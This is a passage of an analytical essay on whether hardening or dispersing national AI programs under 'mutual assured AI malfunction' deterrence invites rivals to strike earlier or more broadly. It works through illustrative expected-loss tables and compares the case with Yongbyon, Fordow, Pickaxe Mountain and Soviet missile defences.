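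He accepts that leaders who wrongly expected a sudden advantage might attack anyway. Karl Mueller gives this possibility more weight. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that deterrence depends less on how fast AGI is actually progressing than on how fast decision-makers believe it is.

Sarah Kreps, in another chapter, thinks the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI arrives. When states cannot tell whether a rival's measures are defensive, they tend to assume the worst, and striking early can seem rational. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps expects the period before AGI to last 15 to 30 years and concludes that faster development could be safer if governments can observe enough of it through published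 tests and signs of computing use.

Miles Brundage disagrees in the same collection, predicting that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. He also thinks racing makes developers cut corners on safety. Even if the uncertain period is short, a state that believes a rival is close to neutralizing its nuclear deterrent may feel it has to strike first.

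A rival that doesn't know whether a program is dangerous may hesitate to attack it, so Kreps's argument does not show that uncertainty always favors an attack. According to the forum post on Fearon, learning more about an opponent's AI could make a country more frightened. In the waiting example, better information saves a harmless program from attack but exposes a dangerous one to attack. The worst case is a rival that expects to learn soon whether a program is dangerous, but only after the protection is working.

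## When would it lead to a wider attack?

Protection can lead to a wider attack when it makes narrow strikes pointless but the rival still has a larger option that it prefers to accepting the program. In the last example, a rival that learned the truth too late could do nothing about it, but a major power would usually have other targets.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a rival to consider targets outside the AI program. They write that burying a data center would be slow and costly, and that states "could threaten non-AI assets to deter the project long before it goes online". They give this as a reason protection would fail, but it also implies that a state could endanger its other assets by making its AI program safer.

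### What could a rival attack instead?

The simplest way to widen an attack is to hit more sites. If a program can survive the loss of any two sites, a rival can plan to destroy five, much as the United States answered Soviet missile defenses with more warheads. The Russian internet company Yandex had practiced for the loss of one of its six data centers, but Ukrainian drones hit three within four days in October 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026). Yandex used its other sites to restore most key cloud services within days, but its AI research will probably take much longer to recover because all three of its supercomputers were in the data centers that were hit. The attack is evidence that a wider strike can overwhelm spare capacity, but nothing suggests that Ukraine hit three sites because Yandex was prepared to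 lose one.

A rival could also attack infrastructure the sites share. A dozen well-defended data centers may still depend on one power grid. When Ukrainian drones attacked a data center belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, they also targeted energy infrastructure next to it, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian drones strike Sberbank mega data center in Saratov Oblast* (2026).

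Cutting off the chip supply would work more slowly. It would not stop a program that already has its chips, but it could keep it from recovering after a strike. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Connor Martin expects Russia to struggle to replace the American-designed chips in Yandex's supercomputers. A rival could similarly carry out a limited strike and then try to block replacements. Against an American program, that might mean interfering with production in Taiwan, which would hurt every country that buys chips made there.

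A threat to assets unrelated to AI works only if the state gives in, because carrying it out would not disable the AI program. Putting the program in a bunker does not defend against such a threat. But if the state refuses, the rival must either back down or start a conflict that leaves the program running.

Iran's threats against data centers widened during its war with the United States and Israel. After the attacks on Amazon's sites in March 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guards declared facilities in the region linked to 18 American technology and AI companies to be legitimate targets, according to the Chinese news service 财联社's *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026). In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centers and their undersea cables would be targets if fighting resumed. By then, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) was reportedly planning to disperse and harden its largest AI project.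 The timing is consistent with Iran broadening its targets in response to that plan, but Iran may have had other reasons for adding the cables.

### The example with a broad attack

Suppose the rival in the running example could also launch a broad attack that would stop the program with probability 0.75. The rival would lose 60 by launching this attack. As before, it would lose 30 by launching a narrow strike and 100 if a dangerous program succeeded. The table gives the rival's expected loss once it has confirmed that the program is dangerous. All the numbers are illustrative.

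| Choice once the danger is confirmed | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow strike on an unprotected program (*p* = 0.6) | 30 + 0.4 × 100 | 70 |
| Broad attack | 60 + 0.25 × 100 | 85 |
| Do nothing | 100 | 100 |
| Narrow strike on a protected program (*p* = 0.2) | 30 + 0.8 × 100 | 110 |

The rival prefers a narrow strike if the program is unprotected and a broad attack if it is protected. It switches to a broad attack when *p* falls below 0.45. A narrow strike is still better than doing nothing until *p* falls below 0.3, so a rival may widen its attack while a narrow strike would still be worthwhile.

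A credible threat of a broad attack can also remove the pressure to attack early. Without the broad option, a rival that heard about unfinished protection expected to lose 54 by striking at once and 60 by waiting, so it struck. With the broad option in reserve, its expected loss from waiting falls to 0.6 × 85 = 51. The rival can then let the protection go ahead, find out whether the program is dangerous, and attack broadly only if it is.

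This is good for a state with a harmless program, which now escapes attack altogether, but it may be worse for everyone else. Instead of a narrow strike that was certain to happen, there is now a 60% chance of a broad attack, and the rival considers only its own losses. If the broad attack would do more than about 1.7 times as much harm to bystanders as the narrow one, their expected harm goes up.

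The rival also has to be fairly confident that it would learn the truth in time and then be able and willing to carry out the broad attack. Let *s* be the chance of this. The expected loss from waiting is 60 − 9*s*, so waiting is better than an immediate narrow strike only if *s* is above two-thirds. When the program was going to stay unprotected, a one-third chance of learning the truth in time was enough. Keeping a broad attack in reserve is a weaker reason to wait because carrying one out brings such large losses.

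Protection might also weaken the broad attack, especially if it covered more than the data centers, as in Michael Mazarr's strategy. If the broad attack's chance of success fell below 0.7, the rival would again do better to launch a narrow strike before the data centers were protected. Below 0.6, a broad attack would be worse than doing nothing, even against a program known to be dangerous.

### Could the attack be both earlier and broader?

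In the example, an immediate broad attack costs the rival 60 + 0.6 × 25 = 75, which is worse than never attacking. Three things would have to change before it became the best choice:

- **The rival must be nearly sure of the danger.** An immediate broad attack is better than doing nothing only if *q*, the probability that the program is dangerous, is above 0.8.
- **Narrow strikes must already be poor.** If *q* is 0.9 and *p* is still 0.6, a narrow strike costs 66 and a broad attack costs 82.5. If *p* has fallen to 0.2, the narrow strike costs 102.
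- **The broad option must be closing as well.** Otherwise the rival can wait for confirmation, which at *q* = 0.9 costs only 76.5.

This combination is probably rare, but the order in which a state protects its facilities and supplies could make it more likely. Suppose the state finishes hardening its data centers, then announces that it will soon have separate power supplies and its own chip factories. The rival has lost its narrow option and is about to lose its broad one. If the state had protected its power and chip supplies first, the rival would still have had a usable narrow strike during those years. The state would then have risked an early strike, but a smaller one.

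### Who else would be in danger?

A dispersed program is likely to share buildings, power lines or neighborhoods with civilian services. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI data centers in remote places for this reason. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), remote sites suit training, which can happen almost anywhere, better than they suit answering users' questions, which works better on computers near those users, and so often near cities.

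A rival might not be able to ignore the computers near cities. In an intelligence recursion, the AI researchers would be trained models running on many chips, and Brookings counts running models for research as part of frontier development. If the state could move this work among ordinary commercial sites, a frightened rival might regard all of them as part of the program and attack them all. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that inspections would reduce the risk of this "blanket sabotage" by distinguishing dangerous projects from everyday services.

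The attacks on Yandex give some idea of what blanket sabotage would do. Two of the three sites ran both cloud services and AI, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The Associated Press describes failed payments, taxi drivers who couldn't reach their passengers, and courts that reportedly postponed hearings. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports similar trouble with banking and delivery apps after the Iranian strikes. The American military also uses Amazon's cloud, and Iranian media said the attack on the Bahrain site was meant to identify the role of such centers in supporting enemy military activities. It isn't known whether the strikes affected any military work, but civilian customers lost service.

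Some of that damage was permanent. Amazon divides its cloud in the UAE into three zones so that customers can keep working if one fails, but the strikes knocked out two of them (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*). Six months later, Amazon said it could not recover data stored only in one of the UAE zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Most customers had restarted elsewhere from backups or surviving copies.

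The presence of civilians might also discourage an attack, if Karl Mueller is right that it makes threats of retaliation more credible. If those threats raised the rival's loss from a broad attack from 60 to more than 75, the rival would rather accept the program. Placing AI sites among civilians could therefore make an attack less likely, but more civilians would die if the state had misjudged its rival and was attacked anyway.

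Spreading training clusters abroad extends the risk to other countries. Brookings warns that if the United States came to depend on overseas clusters, it might have to make new commitments to defend them. An attack on an American program could then also be an attack on an ally that had no part in the original dispute. Brookings adds that no agreement with a host government can guarantee a site's physical safety, and that hardening may not reliably stop sustained attacks by cheap drones or protect the power supply.

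The UAE will probably replace most of a planned 10-square-mile AI campus with a network of data centers around the country, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Officials are considering putting some underground and the most sensitive inside mountains. The first phase is on the original site, near an air base that hosts American troops and that Iran has attacked. Spreading out the rest would reduce what the UAE could lose in one strike, but would also put potential targets in more parts of the country.

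Storage abroad has worked better for Ukraine, which keeps critical data on servers in allied European countries. The Associated Press says this has helped limit the damage from Russian attacks. To destroy those copies, Russia would have to attack countries it is not at war with. Iran, by contrast, was willing to strike Gulf states that hosted American forces. Placing a program in another country therefore protects it only if the rival is afraid to widen the war. Data is also much easier to duplicate abroad than a training cluster, so Ukraine's success is weak evidence that a state could protect its most important AI projects this way.

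### Would a rival risk nuclear retaliation?

Hendrycks and colleagues note that MAIM would exist alongside nuclear deterrence rather than replace it. A rival planning a broad attack on a nuclear power would have to consider both. The loss of 60 in the example does not include nuclear retaliation. Suppose retaliation would add a loss of 1,000, ten times the loss from the dangerous program. Even a very small risk of retaliation would then change the rival's decision.

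| Chance that a broad attack brings nuclear retaliation | Best choice if protection is unfinished | Best choice if protection already works |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | Wait, and attack broadly if the program proves dangerous | Wait, and attack broadly if the program proves dangerous |
| 0.5% to 1.5% | Narrow strike now | Wait, and attack broadly if the program proves dangerous |
| Above 1.5% | Narrow strike now | Accept the program |

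If the risk of nuclear retaliation is 0.5%, the broad attack's expected loss rises from 60 to 65, and waiting becomes no better than an immediate narrow strike. At 1.5%, it rises to 75, and the broad attack is no better than doing nothing. For leaders who thought the program would be as bad as nuclear retaliation, the two thresholds would be ten times higher, at 5% and 15%.

A state could thus make an early strike more likely if it threatened nuclear retaliation against broad attacks before its protection was finished, because the rival would no longer have a reason to wait. To prevent this, the threat would also have to cover narrow strikes. In the example, a 0.6% chance of nuclear retaliation is enough to make an immediate narrow strike no better for the rival than accepting the program, again assuming that retaliation would mean a loss of 1,000 for the rival. But a threat to use nuclear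 weapons over a single data center might be hard to believe.

The war in Ukraine is some evidence that attacks on data centers do not automatically lead to nuclear use. Ukraine hit the leading AI computers in Russia, a nuclear power, and Russia kept attacking Ukrainian data centers with conventional weapons. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026) describes one such attack on October 19. But the two countries had been fighting a full-scale war for more than four years, and Russia was so far behind in AI that Martin expects the strikes to have minimal effect on the global race. American or Chinese leaders might react very differently to a peacetime attack on a program they thought was close to superintelligence.

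The nuclear risk also depends on the type of broad attack. If the RAND critics are right that neither country could hit hundreds of targets in the other without nuclear weapons, a physical attack on a very widely dispersed program would mean nuclear war. Blocking the supply of chips would be less dangerous, though slower. The risk from a large cyberattack on the power grid is between these two, since American policy has left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

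A rival that considers wider attacks too risky must choose between striking narrowly before the protection works and accepting the program.

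## How did rivals react to protected nuclear sites and missile defences?

No government has yet had to respond publicly to an AI program that could survive attack, so the closest evidence comes from nuclear weapons. Rivals learned of North Korea's centrifuge hall at Yongbyon, Iran's buried plant at Fordow and the Soviet missile defenses of the 1960s, and had to interpret what the protection meant. These three cases can show that a reaction is possible, but not how often it occurs. They are also famous because they caused alarm, and a protected site that worried nobody would be much harder to find in the historical record.

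### North Korea shows a centrifuge hall

In 2009, North Korea announced that it was enriching uranium, and its officials later complained that nobody had believed them. On November 12, 2010, they showed an enrichment plant to three researchers from Stanford University, including Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. *A Return Trip to North Korea’s Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (Hecker, 2010) describes his surprise at seeing more than a thousand centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, from an observation deck. The chief process engineer said the plant had 2,000. Hecker estimated that they could produce up to two tonnes of reactor fuel a year, or up to 40 kilograms of bomb fuel if the North Koreans reconfigured them.

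The guides said they had finished the plant a few days earlier and that it was already running. Hecker could not confirm this. An official told him that anyone could see from the control room's monitors that the plant was making reactor fuel, but the guides hurried him past them before he could make sense of them. The engineer admitted that his team had not wanted to show the plant and was following orders, so the visit was a message from the leadership. Hecker (2010) noted in *Return trip to North Korea*, his slides for a talk in Washington that month, that his hosts had "a specific message for each visit".

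The hall stood above ground with almost no protection, and satellites could photograph its blue roof. Hecker was more worried about a plant he had not seen. He had been inside the building in February 2008, when it was a workshop for fuel rods, and North Korea had since filled it with centrifuges without outsiders detecting the change. A second plant of the same size or larger, set up to make bomb fuel, could be just as hard to find.

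So the visit revealed one easy target and gave the United States a reason to suspect others. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack had a 90% chance of destroying the hall, and that American officials saw a 50% chance that a second plant existed. An attack would then have had a 45% chance of stopping enrichment. But if American agencies had not known about the hall before the visit, an attack at that time would have had almost no chance of stopping enrichment. Showing the hall may therefore have made an attack more promising, but the United States still did not attack.

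The day after the visit, Hecker described the plant to two American diplomats, Stephen Bosworth and Sung Kim, in *Quick-look heads up about DPRK visit* (2010). Bosworth publicly called the news provocative but said it was not a crisis. The United States kept seeking a negotiated freeze, and in February 2012 North Korea agreed to suspend enrichment at Yongbyon in a deal that included American food aid. The deal collapsed that spring over a rocket launch.

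Fear of retaliation explains this outcome better than the reading in which a rival decides that attacking is pointless. North Korean artillery could devastate Seoul, and Hecker estimated that the country had enough plutonium for four to eight simple bombs. The Clinton administration had considered bombing Yongbyon in 1994, when North Korea's known nuclear program was concentrated there, but the likely consequences of a war weighed heavily against it. Fear of retaliation was therefore restraining the United States long before anyone saw the centrifuge hall. Hecker wrote that an attack was "out of the question", and he did not think the new plant fundamentally changed American security.

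The case shows that a rival can learn of a program it probably cannot eliminate and leave it alone, but it is weak evidence that the rival held back because the program was protected. North Korea has kept building since then. According to CSIS's *Suspected Uranium Enrichment Building at Yongbyon Complete* (2026), satellite images from April 2026 show that another building at the complex, widely thought to be a new enrichment plant, is finished.

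### Fordow and the "zone of immunity"

In September 2009, Barack Obama and the leaders of Britain and France publicly revealed that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Iran had told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about the plant only days earlier, apparently because it had learned that the secret was out. Obama said that the plant's size and layout did not fit a peaceful program. The plant did not start enriching uranium until the end of 2011, so Iran's rivals knew about the protected site for more than two years before it was in use.

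Ehud Barak, then Israel's defense minister, told CNN in November 2011 that it would take "probably three quarters" of a year before nobody could do anything practical about Iran's nuclear program, according to The Forward's *Iran Only Year Away From Bomb*. He argued that Iran was entering what he called a zone of immunity by adding redundancy and spreading its work over more sites, with more hidden parts, so his concern was dispersal as well as the thickness of the rock.

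Barak thought Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not yet ordered a bomb to be built and wanted to make the program safe from attack first. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) pointed out that this overturned the usual understanding of the redline, under which the order would have been the trigger. Barak's argument was that Israel might have to attack before Iran decided to build a bomb, because the program was becoming protected. This matches the second reading almost exactly as a MAIM theorist would describe it.

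Israel did not attack, though. The approach of the zone convinced Barak that Israel should strike, but it was not enough to get a strike approved. LobeLog's *The Attack on Iran that Wasn’t*, a review of Barak's memoirs, describes how he pressed senior ministers between late 2010 and autumn 2012 to authorize a strike before the zone began. The Los Angeles Times' *Israel abuzz over reports that attacks on Iran were planned, abandoned* (2015) reports that Barak later described three occasions in those years when plans for a strike fell through, each for a different reason. In his own account in Tablet, he disputes the view of the military chief of staff, Gabi Ashkenazi, that Israel's forces were not ready, and says that Israeli leaders came to expect the zone to begin late in 2012.

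The United States also had more time than Israel, because it was developing a bomb that Israel did not have. That bomb, the GBU-57, weighs 30,000 pounds, and only the American B-2 bomber can carry it in combat. Work on it had started before Fordow became public, but Fordow gave the designers an obvious target. Croucher (2026), in *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt*, writes that the eventual attack drew on more than 15 years of study, including the work of two Pentagon specialists who had watched Iran dig the site. An attacker can keep improving its weapons and its knowledge of a buried site, while the mountain protecting the site stays much the same.

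Negotiators also used the extra time to reach the 2015 nuclear deal, which ended uranium enrichment at Fordow. Iran resumed enrichment there only after the United States left the agreement.

### Why did the attack come in 2025?

Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, and American bombers hit the Fordow enrichment plant on June 22. Fordow had first enriched uranium more than 13 years earlier, so its approaching completion cannot explain the timing. But by 2025, attacking had become less dangerous. Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's main ally in Lebanon, in 2024. The Assad government in Syria, another ally, fell that December, and Israeli strikes had damaged Iran's air defenses. Iran's nuclear program had also become more alarming. Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. With further enrichment, that is theoretically enough for about ten bombs, based on the IAEA yardstick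 of 42 kilograms per bomb cited in Fortune (2025).

Monash Lens' *Israel’s attack on Iran* (2025) adds more immediate reasons, such as clear summer weather and an IAEA resolution on June 12 that gave Israel some legal cover. Iran's rivals had become more willing to attack Fordow, even though it was still buried just as deeply. A state that relies on burial can therefore become less safe without any change to the site.

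On June 12, Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network there, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA had planned to inspect it the next day, but Israel began bombing first. Despite the timing, the disclosure is very unlikely to have provoked the attack, because a campaign of that size takes much longer than a day to prepare, and Monash Lens writes that Donald Trump already knew it was coming.

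The strike on Fordow exploited the buried plant's need for air. CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026) reports that the plant was at least 80 meters down, while the GBU-57 bomb can penetrate about 60. The Americans dropped 12 of the bombs above a ventilation shaft. They dropped them in pairs, with the second bomb falling into the crater left by the first, so that the blast could travel down into the centrifuge hall. Iran had tried to add protection at the last minute. Satellite photographs in *Fortune* show trucks and bulldozers at the site from June 19, and Iran had sealed the tunnel entrances with dirt before the bombers came.

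The attackers still do not know how much damage they did. As Croucher recounts, a leaked intelligence assessment put the setback at a few months, the defense secretary said years, and the Pentagon's spokesman estimated one to two years. In November 2026, Reuters reported that Iran had not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites, and that the IAEA did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Protection can therefore reduce the value of an attack even when the bombs get through, because the attacker may not know whether it has to attack again.

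### Pickaxe Mountain and the war of 2026

Iran decided to build its deepest known nuclear site, which Westerners call Pickaxe Mountain, in response to a fire at a Natanz centrifuge workshop in July 2020. Sabotage probably caused the fire. Iran's nuclear chief then announced that a larger replacement for the workshop would go "in the heart of the mountain" nearby, as CSIS recounts. Iran had thus announced the protection years before it would be ready, which should most tempt a rival to attack early. But its rivals did not attack the site, even when they bombed Natanz in June 2025.

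Iran then sped up the work. In mid-February 2026, satellite images showed new concrete at a tunnel entrance with rock and soil piled on top of it, according to Fox News. On February 28, the United States and Israel began a second, much larger war. Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told Fox News (2026) that new underground bunkers would have made Iran's missile and nuclear programs "immune within months". He added, "If no action was taken now, no action could be taken in the future." He repeated the argument on March 12, in remarks published by the Center for Israel Education (2026). Trump also mentioned a new site "protected by granite".

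These statements very clearly express the second reading, but the leaders who made them had just started a war and may have been justifying it more than explaining it. In written testimony quoted by Time (2026), Tulsi Gabbard, the American intelligence chief, said that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capacity since the 2025 strikes. In her spoken testimony, reported by Al-Monitor (2026), she said that Iran had been trying to recover and still intended to rebuild. Neither version supports Trump's claim that Iran had been two weeks from a nuclear weapon, though both are consistent with Iran having been building shelters for later use.

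Oddly, the attackers also did not bomb Pickaxe Mountain. Cook (2026), in *What a US nuclear strike on Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain could look like*, confirms that the United States did not strike it in June 2025 or in the months of attacks that began in February 2026. If little time remained, as Netanyahu claimed, it should have been one of the first targets. Perhaps the tunnels were already too deep, or the missile bunkers were more urgent.

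Meanwhile, American and Israeli forces hit more than 7,800 other targets in less than three weeks and killed Khamenei. The war was therefore broad and, by Netanyahu's account, early. Netanyahu also said he wanted to create the conditions for Iranians to form a new government. That aim explains the breadth of the campaign better than the possibility that protecting one part of the nuclear program pushed rivals into a wider attack.

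In July, Ben-Yishai (2026) argued in *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* that an attack would require proof of nuclear activity, fresh stocks of the heavy bombs, and planning accurate to within meters. Such proof is hard to get. After six years of satellite monitoring, CSIS could neither confirm nor refute an Israeli claim that Iran had moved centrifuges into the mountain, though continuing construction suggested the site could not yet enrich uranium. Construction continued rapidly even after Iran signed a memorandum in June promising to leave its nuclear program as it was.

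On November 26, Trump said the United States "would absolutely hit" Pickaxe Mountain but had not seen "any real activity there", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pickaxe Mountain will be target if US strikes Iran again*. In the earlier example's terms, he was waiting to learn whether the program was dangerous. Meanwhile, the United States seems to be preparing for a possible strike. *Work At Underground Test Site A New Indicator Of Possible Strikes* (Trevithick, 2026) links construction at an American weapons test site in New Mexico to the problem of attacking Pickaxe Mountain.

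The depth of the site has also led to talk of using nuclear weapons. The broadcaster Tucker Carlson claimed, without evidence, that the United States might soon use one on Iran. The White House said he had no insight into its planning, and Trump has said he would not use a nuclear weapon. Croucher cites a 2005 National Research Council study, which found that a nuclear bomb designed to burrow into the ground could badly damage granite tunnels 150 meters down, but could not go deep enough to contain its own blast. A cheaper option is to collapse the entrances with cruise missiles, as the United States did at Isfahan, though Iran could then start digging back in.

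Barak predicted a wider attack more directly in an interview with Borger (2024), *Israel may launch 'symbolic' attack on Iran nuclear facilities, says Ehud Barak*. He thought it was too late to set Iran's nuclear program back significantly and expected Israel to hit the country's oil industry instead. The table compares three Israeli forecasts with what followed.

| Forecast | What followed |
|---|---|
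| November 2011: within about nine months, nobody will be able to do anything practical | No strike at the time; American bombs hit Fordow in June 2025 |
| October 2024: it is too late to set the program back much, so a massive attack on oil is likely | Israel avoided oil sites that month, then attacked the nuclear program eight months later |
| March 2026: without a war, new bunkers would have been immune within months | By late November, the United States was still threatening to bomb Pickaxe Mountain |

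The first two forecasts were too pessimistic about what an attack could do, and it is too early to judge the third. Barak may have been right about Israel's own weapons in 2011 but wrong that "no one" could act. The forecasts suggest leaders can easily misjudge when protection will start to work. A rival that believed such a forecast might attack years before it had to.

### Soviet missile defenses and American warheads

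The Soviet Union revealed its missile defenses partly by parading them. According to *NAC ABM Briefing MAR 1967* (1967), an American briefing, it displayed an interceptor, which Western officials called Galosh, in a Moscow parade in 1964 and was deploying the system around the capital by March 1967. It was also building a second defensive system, which American analysts called Tallinn, in several other parts of the country. The analysts thought Tallinn was mainly for shooting down aircraft.

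The American response went well beyond what was needed to counter Galosh. As part of it, the United States put several warheads on each missile and aimed them at separate targets, a technology known as MIRV. This let an attacker exhaust a missile defence with fewer missiles. The Soviets eventually deployed 64 interceptors around Moscow. If each could stop one warhead, it would take 64 single-warhead missiles to use them all up, but only 22 missiles with three warheads each. The United States began deploying a three-warhead missile, the Minuteman III, in 1970.

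The United States also planned to destroy the defenses. Declassified records described in Unredacted (2017) show that it aimed about 10% of its land-based intercontinental missiles at Soviet missile defenses. Most may have been meant for the radars and interceptors around Moscow, and others for the Tallinn sites. American planners did this even though they knew ways for their warheads to evade the defenses. The defenses around Moscow therefore drew more nuclear weapons toward the city. The United States also decided to build a light missile defense of its own, a decision the National Security Archive attributes partly to pressure from Congress and the military.

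This case supports the third reading, but only as evidence about planning, because the United States prepared a larger attack and never carried it out. It also wanted the extra warheads mainly to keep its ability to retaliate, whereas a rival planning to sabotage an AI program would want to attack first.

American planners seem to have prepared for a much larger missile defense than the Soviets were building. *Col. Wood's Papers on the ABM Study*, a top-secret memorandum, summarizes an argument that the United States hardly needed more intelligence on Soviet missile defenses, because it had already built or planned enough to overwhelm a far greater threat than its analysts expected. One exception was the possibility that the Soviets might upgrade the Tallinn system, which was probably meant for aircraft, to stop missiles.

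Soviet defenses were not the only reason for MIRV, and perhaps not the main one. Melvin Laird, the defense secretary from 1969, told senators that MIRV was unrelated to Galosh, since Congress had started funding the technology before the United States knew about the Moscow deployment. Time reported that Pentagon planners had long considered single-warhead missiles inefficient because of the price of each missile and the space needed to store it. The United States also kept deploying MIRVs after the 1972 ABM Treaty limited the defenses they were meant to overcome.

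The Soviet Union later did much the same. Daniel Buchonnet's *MIRV* (1976), a classified history from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, opens with the question of why the Soviets were putting multiple warheads on their new missiles when neither the United States nor China had extensive missile defenses. Rivals evidently have reasons to add warheads even when there is little protection to overcome. Galosh probably made the American MIRV program easier to justify and harder to stop. The House Subcommittee on National Security Policy and Scientific Developments held hearings on the technology in 1969, when 113 members of Congress had sponsored resolutions for a moratorium, but the United States began deployment the following year.

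### How well do the cases apply to AI?

Iran was the only one of the three states without nuclear weapons, and the only one whose protected sites came under open attack. If nuclear weapons were the decisive difference, an American or Chinese AI program is more like Yongbyon or Galosh than Fordow, and a rival would be more likely to build up its own forces than to bomb it. A large AI project in a country without nuclear weapons, such as the United Arab Emirates, would be closer to Iran's position. But we can't tell from these cases how much protection would matter between nuclear powers, because fear of retaliation could explain the restraint by itself. The cases are also weaker evidence about covert sabotage, which carries a smaller risk of war. At Natanz, suspected sabotage came years before the bombing and led Iran to build deeper underground.

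Nuclear programs are easier to measure than AI programs. Hecker estimated how much bomb fuel the Yongbyon plant could make in a year after only one short visit and a few answers. He also thought that inspectors or instruments at the site could easily show whether the plant was making reactor fuel or bomb fuel. A visitor would learn much less from counting the chips in a data center, as DeepSeek's R1 showed. But a huge data center is much harder to hide than a centrifuge hall. A rival would probably know where most of an AI program was but be unsure what it was doing, so waiting for proof would be less useful than it has been at Pickaxe Mountain.

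The outcome of an attack on an AI program is even harder to judge because a model's weights can be copied. Inspectors could in principle find and weigh Iran's 440 kilograms of enriched uranium, but nobody could be sure of finding every copy of a model's weights, and one surviving copy would save the model. A rival might conclude that an attack was pointless, or that it had to destroy the chips needed to run the copies, which would mean hitting far more sites. Nuclear technology also spreads, and Hecker saw signs that North Korea had learned from Pakistan how to build centrifuges. But North Korea still had to make or buy 2,000 machines, whereas a thief with enough chips could run a stolen model almost immediately.

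The nuclear cases also moved slowly. Nearly 16 years passed between the exposure of Fordow and the American strike, long enough to negotiate a treaty, develop a better bomb and see several forecasts proved wrong. If an intelligence recursion took only months, leaders who wrongly believed that an AI program was about to become immune to attack might act before they learned they were mistaken. However, a rival that relied on hacking would not need 15 years to develop a new weapon.

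The largest difference between these cases and AI may be that most AI capacity is commercial. Iran had no strong business reason to put centrifuges under a mountain, so burying them was stronger evidence of hostile intent than dispersal by AI companies is. But a rival may worry more about what a site could do later than about what it does now, as American planners did with the Tallinn system. Upgrading the Tallinn sites to stop missiles would have taken years of visible work, while a company could move chips from customer service to AI research by changing software.

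## Can a state protect its program without appearing to seek dominance?

A rival worried about how a data center could be used later has to judge the intentions of the state behind it, and the state's efforts to protect it don't clearly show what those intentions are.

### How protection changes a rival's suspicion

In the earlier illustration about hostile intent, news of protection raised a rival's suspicion from 20% to either 27% or 69%. Both figures come from Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which new evidence should change a belief. Call a state that seeks dominance ambitious and one that only fears sabotage frightened. If ambitious states protect their programs with probability 0.9 and frightened ones with probability 0.6, suspicion becomes

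(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 27%.

In a hypothetical group of 100 states, 20 are ambitious and 80 are frightened. If 18 of the ambitious states and 48 of the frightened ones protect their programs, 27% of the states with protected programs (18 of 66) are ambitious. If only 8 of the frightened states protect theirs, that share rises to 69% (18 of 26).

The difference can determine whether a rival attacks. In the timing example, a rival that sees unfinished protection does better to strike than to accept the program if it puts the chance of danger above 50%, so it would attack the same half-built bunker at 69% but not at 27%.

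A rival can also learn from a state's choice to leave its program exposed. With the first set of numbers, 2 ambitious states and 32 frightened ones make this choice, so a rival that sees no protection should lower its estimate of the chance that the state is ambitious to about 6%. A state that protects its program gives up this reassurance and has to reassure its rivals in some other way.

### What innocent reasons are there?

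Electricity is probably the best innocent reason for dispersal. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* concludes that developers could spread a very large training run over dozens of sites, thousands of kilometers apart, without much extra time or construction cost. They would then not have to find all the power in one place, which is getting harder. Korolov (2026), in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*, reports that many jurisdictions have halted data center construction and that power shortages are delaying other projects. According to the technical note *multicluster training*, OpenAI has confirmed that it used several clusters to train GPT-4.5.

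Opposition from neighbors is another reason to build smaller sites. Lorica (2026), in *There's a catch with smaller AI data centers*, discusses such sites against a background of growing local opposition, including lawsuits over turbines and noise. He also mentions that Anthropic is reportedly spending $3.4 billion on gas-fired generators that could produce 1.7 gigawatts, at undisclosed locations. A suspicious foreign analyst could take those generators for a defense against attacks on the grid, but a company might also buy them because it was short of power.

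Companies also want spare capacity so that one failure doesn't cut off their customers, and they want to stop thieves from copying their models. *AI Security Priorities* treats theft of model weights as a threat alongside attacks on infrastructure. Even Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep weights away from terrorists, so their own proposal includes some protection. After the 2026 drone attacks on data centers in the Gulf and Russia, operators have reason to strengthen their buildings even if they don't seek dominance.

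These reasons explain some measures better than others. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* says that companies still push for giant data centers despite the difficulty of powering them, which suggests that splitting up a training run makes it substantially less efficient. A rival could reasonably wonder why a developer used far more sites than its power supply required. Burial is even harder to explain commercially. The probability that a frightened state would use ordinary dispersal may be 0.6 or more, while the probability that it would build a deep bunker when nobody has attacked the country may be closer to 0.1.

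A state seeking dominance can cite the same power shortages, and innocent reasons reduce suspicion only if the rival knows about them. Permit applications and refusals from electric utilities would probably persuade the rival more than a government statement, because companies produce these documents for other purposes.

### Should a state wait until the protection is finished?

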